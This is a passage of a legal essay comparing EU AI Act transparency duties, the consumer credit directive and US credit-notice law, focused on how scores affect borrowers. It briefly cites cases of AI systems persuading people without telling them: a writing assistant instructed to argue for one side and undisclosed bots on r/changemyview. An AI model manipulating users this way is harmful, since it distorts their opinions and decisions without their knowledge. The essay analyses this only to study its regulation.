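| Article 50 | Telling people they are dealing with an AI system, and marking AI-made content | In force since August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for marking by older systems |
| Article 26 | Telling workers and people subject to certain decisions that a high-risk system is in use | Postponed to December 2027 |
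| Article 86 | Explaining a high-risk system's role in a decision | In force on paper since August 2026 |
| Article 15 | Limiting feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning | Postponed to December 2027 |

The postponed duties start later still, in August 2028, for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices.

Article 5 of the Act bans techniques that work below the level of consciousness and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban applies if a technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, but under Article 5 the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The European Commission accepts in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative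 techniques in training without anyone intending it.

The Act's preamble also says that people may be aware of a technique and still be unable to resist it. This is sensible given the experiments on warnings, and it means a company can't escape the ban just by announcing what it does.

However, the ban covers few of the cases discussed so far. Our borrower's lender doesn't deceive her about the price or impair her judgement, and running out of money isn't a decision. The writing assistant that moved people's opinions on the death penalty comes closer to being covered, but it would be hard to show that any one user suffered significant harm.

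Article 50 requires much less but applies much more widely. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally say that it is artificial. The same rule applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on these duties were still in draft in July 2026.

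A bot like those on r/changemyview would normally have to identify itself under Article 50. But the people who used Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant already knew it was a machine, and they wouldn't have learned from an Article 50 notice that it had instructions to argue for one side.

Under Article 26, the lender would have to tell our borrower that a high-risk system had played a part in the decision about her loan. Article 86 would let her demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, provided that the decision affected her significantly and she believed it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system.

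It is unclear whether she can do this in December 2026. The revised *Article 113* postpones only certain sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay is limited to Chapter III. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027, so the right cannot apply before then. The borrower could reply that her right refers to a published list that includes credit scoring, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to postpone the right. Her reading seems better, but a court would have to settle it. She may do better to use the GDPR, which White & Case say the EU has not yet changed, although amendments are under negotiation.

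She may soon have another option under a revised EU directive on consumer credit, which is due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for an explanation whenever automated processing is involved in assessing their creditworthiness. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The directive doesn't mention the decision's effects on the borrower.

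### Feedback loops as a technical fault

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to naming performativity. It applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Their builders must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops.

This would cover the crime forecasts from earlier if the software kept retraining itself on arrest records that its own hotspots had inflated. It wouldn't cover Captain Deployment's first month, when the forecasts had changed her patrols but not yet the software. It also wouldn't cover a credit model that was never retrained, even if it pushed borrowers into default for ten years. In both cases, the prediction affects people without affecting the system's inputs. Article 15 protects the quality of the system's data, and people benefit only indirectly.

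It also doesn't require builders to tell anyone affected about a loop. Other postponed articles require builders to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware that they may trust its output too much. They also require public bodies and lenders that score individuals to assess the risks of harm to the people affected before using such a system. A conscientious lender might find the effect of its own rates through this assessment, though the Act doesn't require it to look for one.

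Until those duties begin, the main rule about users' knowledge is a general duty on AI literacy, which the Omnibus weakened. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty burdened small companies and didn't suit every kind of business. That may be true of a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but it is less convincing for a bank whose staff set interest rates from scores.

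### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for about half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute anything in it, and the agency has to investigate. The notice must also include any credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it.

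These notices are more practical than a statement that an AI system is in use, because each one goes to a particular person when she has a reason to care and includes a contact she can write to. The rules apply whether or not the lender used AI.

But the reasons can contain very little detail. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently. Four reasons are normally considered enough, so if a model used hundreds of facts about her, the lender may leave out most of what mattered.

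The duty to give reasons also generally stops applying if the lender offers different terms and the applicant accepts them. Our borrower wanted a cheaper loan but took the expensive one, so she would probably get a different notice, stating that her credit report led to worse terms than other customers receive. A lender can avoid sending this notice by giving every applicant their score and some general information about scores. Our borrower would then know her score, with the side effects that Bauer and Gill found, but she wouldn't know that it had raised her rate.

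All these notices present the score as a judgement about the borrower's past that may be mistaken. Being able to dispute mistakes is useful, but a borrower whose record is accurate has nothing to correct, no matter how much the higher payments endanger her.

### Whether people use their rights

Few people seem to use the European rights. In a 2019 survey for the European Commission, a year after the GDPR took effect, about two in five people had heard of the right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Even that last figure may be too high, because people who had once complained to a human about a computer error might have said yes. Low use doesn't prove that people don't want the right, since many may never have learned that a machine had made a decision about them.

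People do better when somebody helps them. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports and dispute mistakes. About a quarter found a potentially important error, and about a fifth got at least one report changed. About one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. The participants were volunteers with unusual support, so the study shows what people can achieve by using their rights with help, not how often they succeed alone.

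Critics of disclosure say that notices inform people without enabling them to do anything. This criticism applies to Article 50, which leaves a user who dislikes talking to a machine with little choice except to stop, but it applies less to a notice that comes with a right to a free report and an agency that must investigate. CK's case falls in between. She had a right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court eventually confirmed, but it helped her little while the company gave empty answers and the city wouldn't enforce the judgment.

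The rights that people have used successfully also involve errors they can recognise themselves. An applicant can spot a wrong address or a debt that isn't hers as soon as she sees it, but even with help with her file, she couldn't tell that a higher interest rate had made her more likely to default.

### From a score to its effect

A doctor who proposes an operation has to tell the patient how it might harm her, because operations are known to change people. The law on scoring, by contrast, mostly treats a score as a statement about someone, so it focuses on whether the statement is accurate and whether she can find out the reasons for it. A borrower may therefore learn that a lender scored her without learning that the score may help bring about what it predicts.

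Legislators have begun to close the gap for large online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services, including recommendation algorithms, harm public debate, users' mental health or other public interests. They must reduce serious risks and publish reports. These reports describe effects on the public in general terms, so a user can't learn from them what a feed has done to her. But the law is based on the assumption that these systems change people, and it requires companies to investigate how.

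Credit agencies and courts have no equivalent duty. A law that only required them to disclose known effects would give them a reason not to look for any, so lawmakers would first have to require them to measure their effects. A lender could run a randomised trial of its rates, report the results to a regulator and include them in its loan offers.
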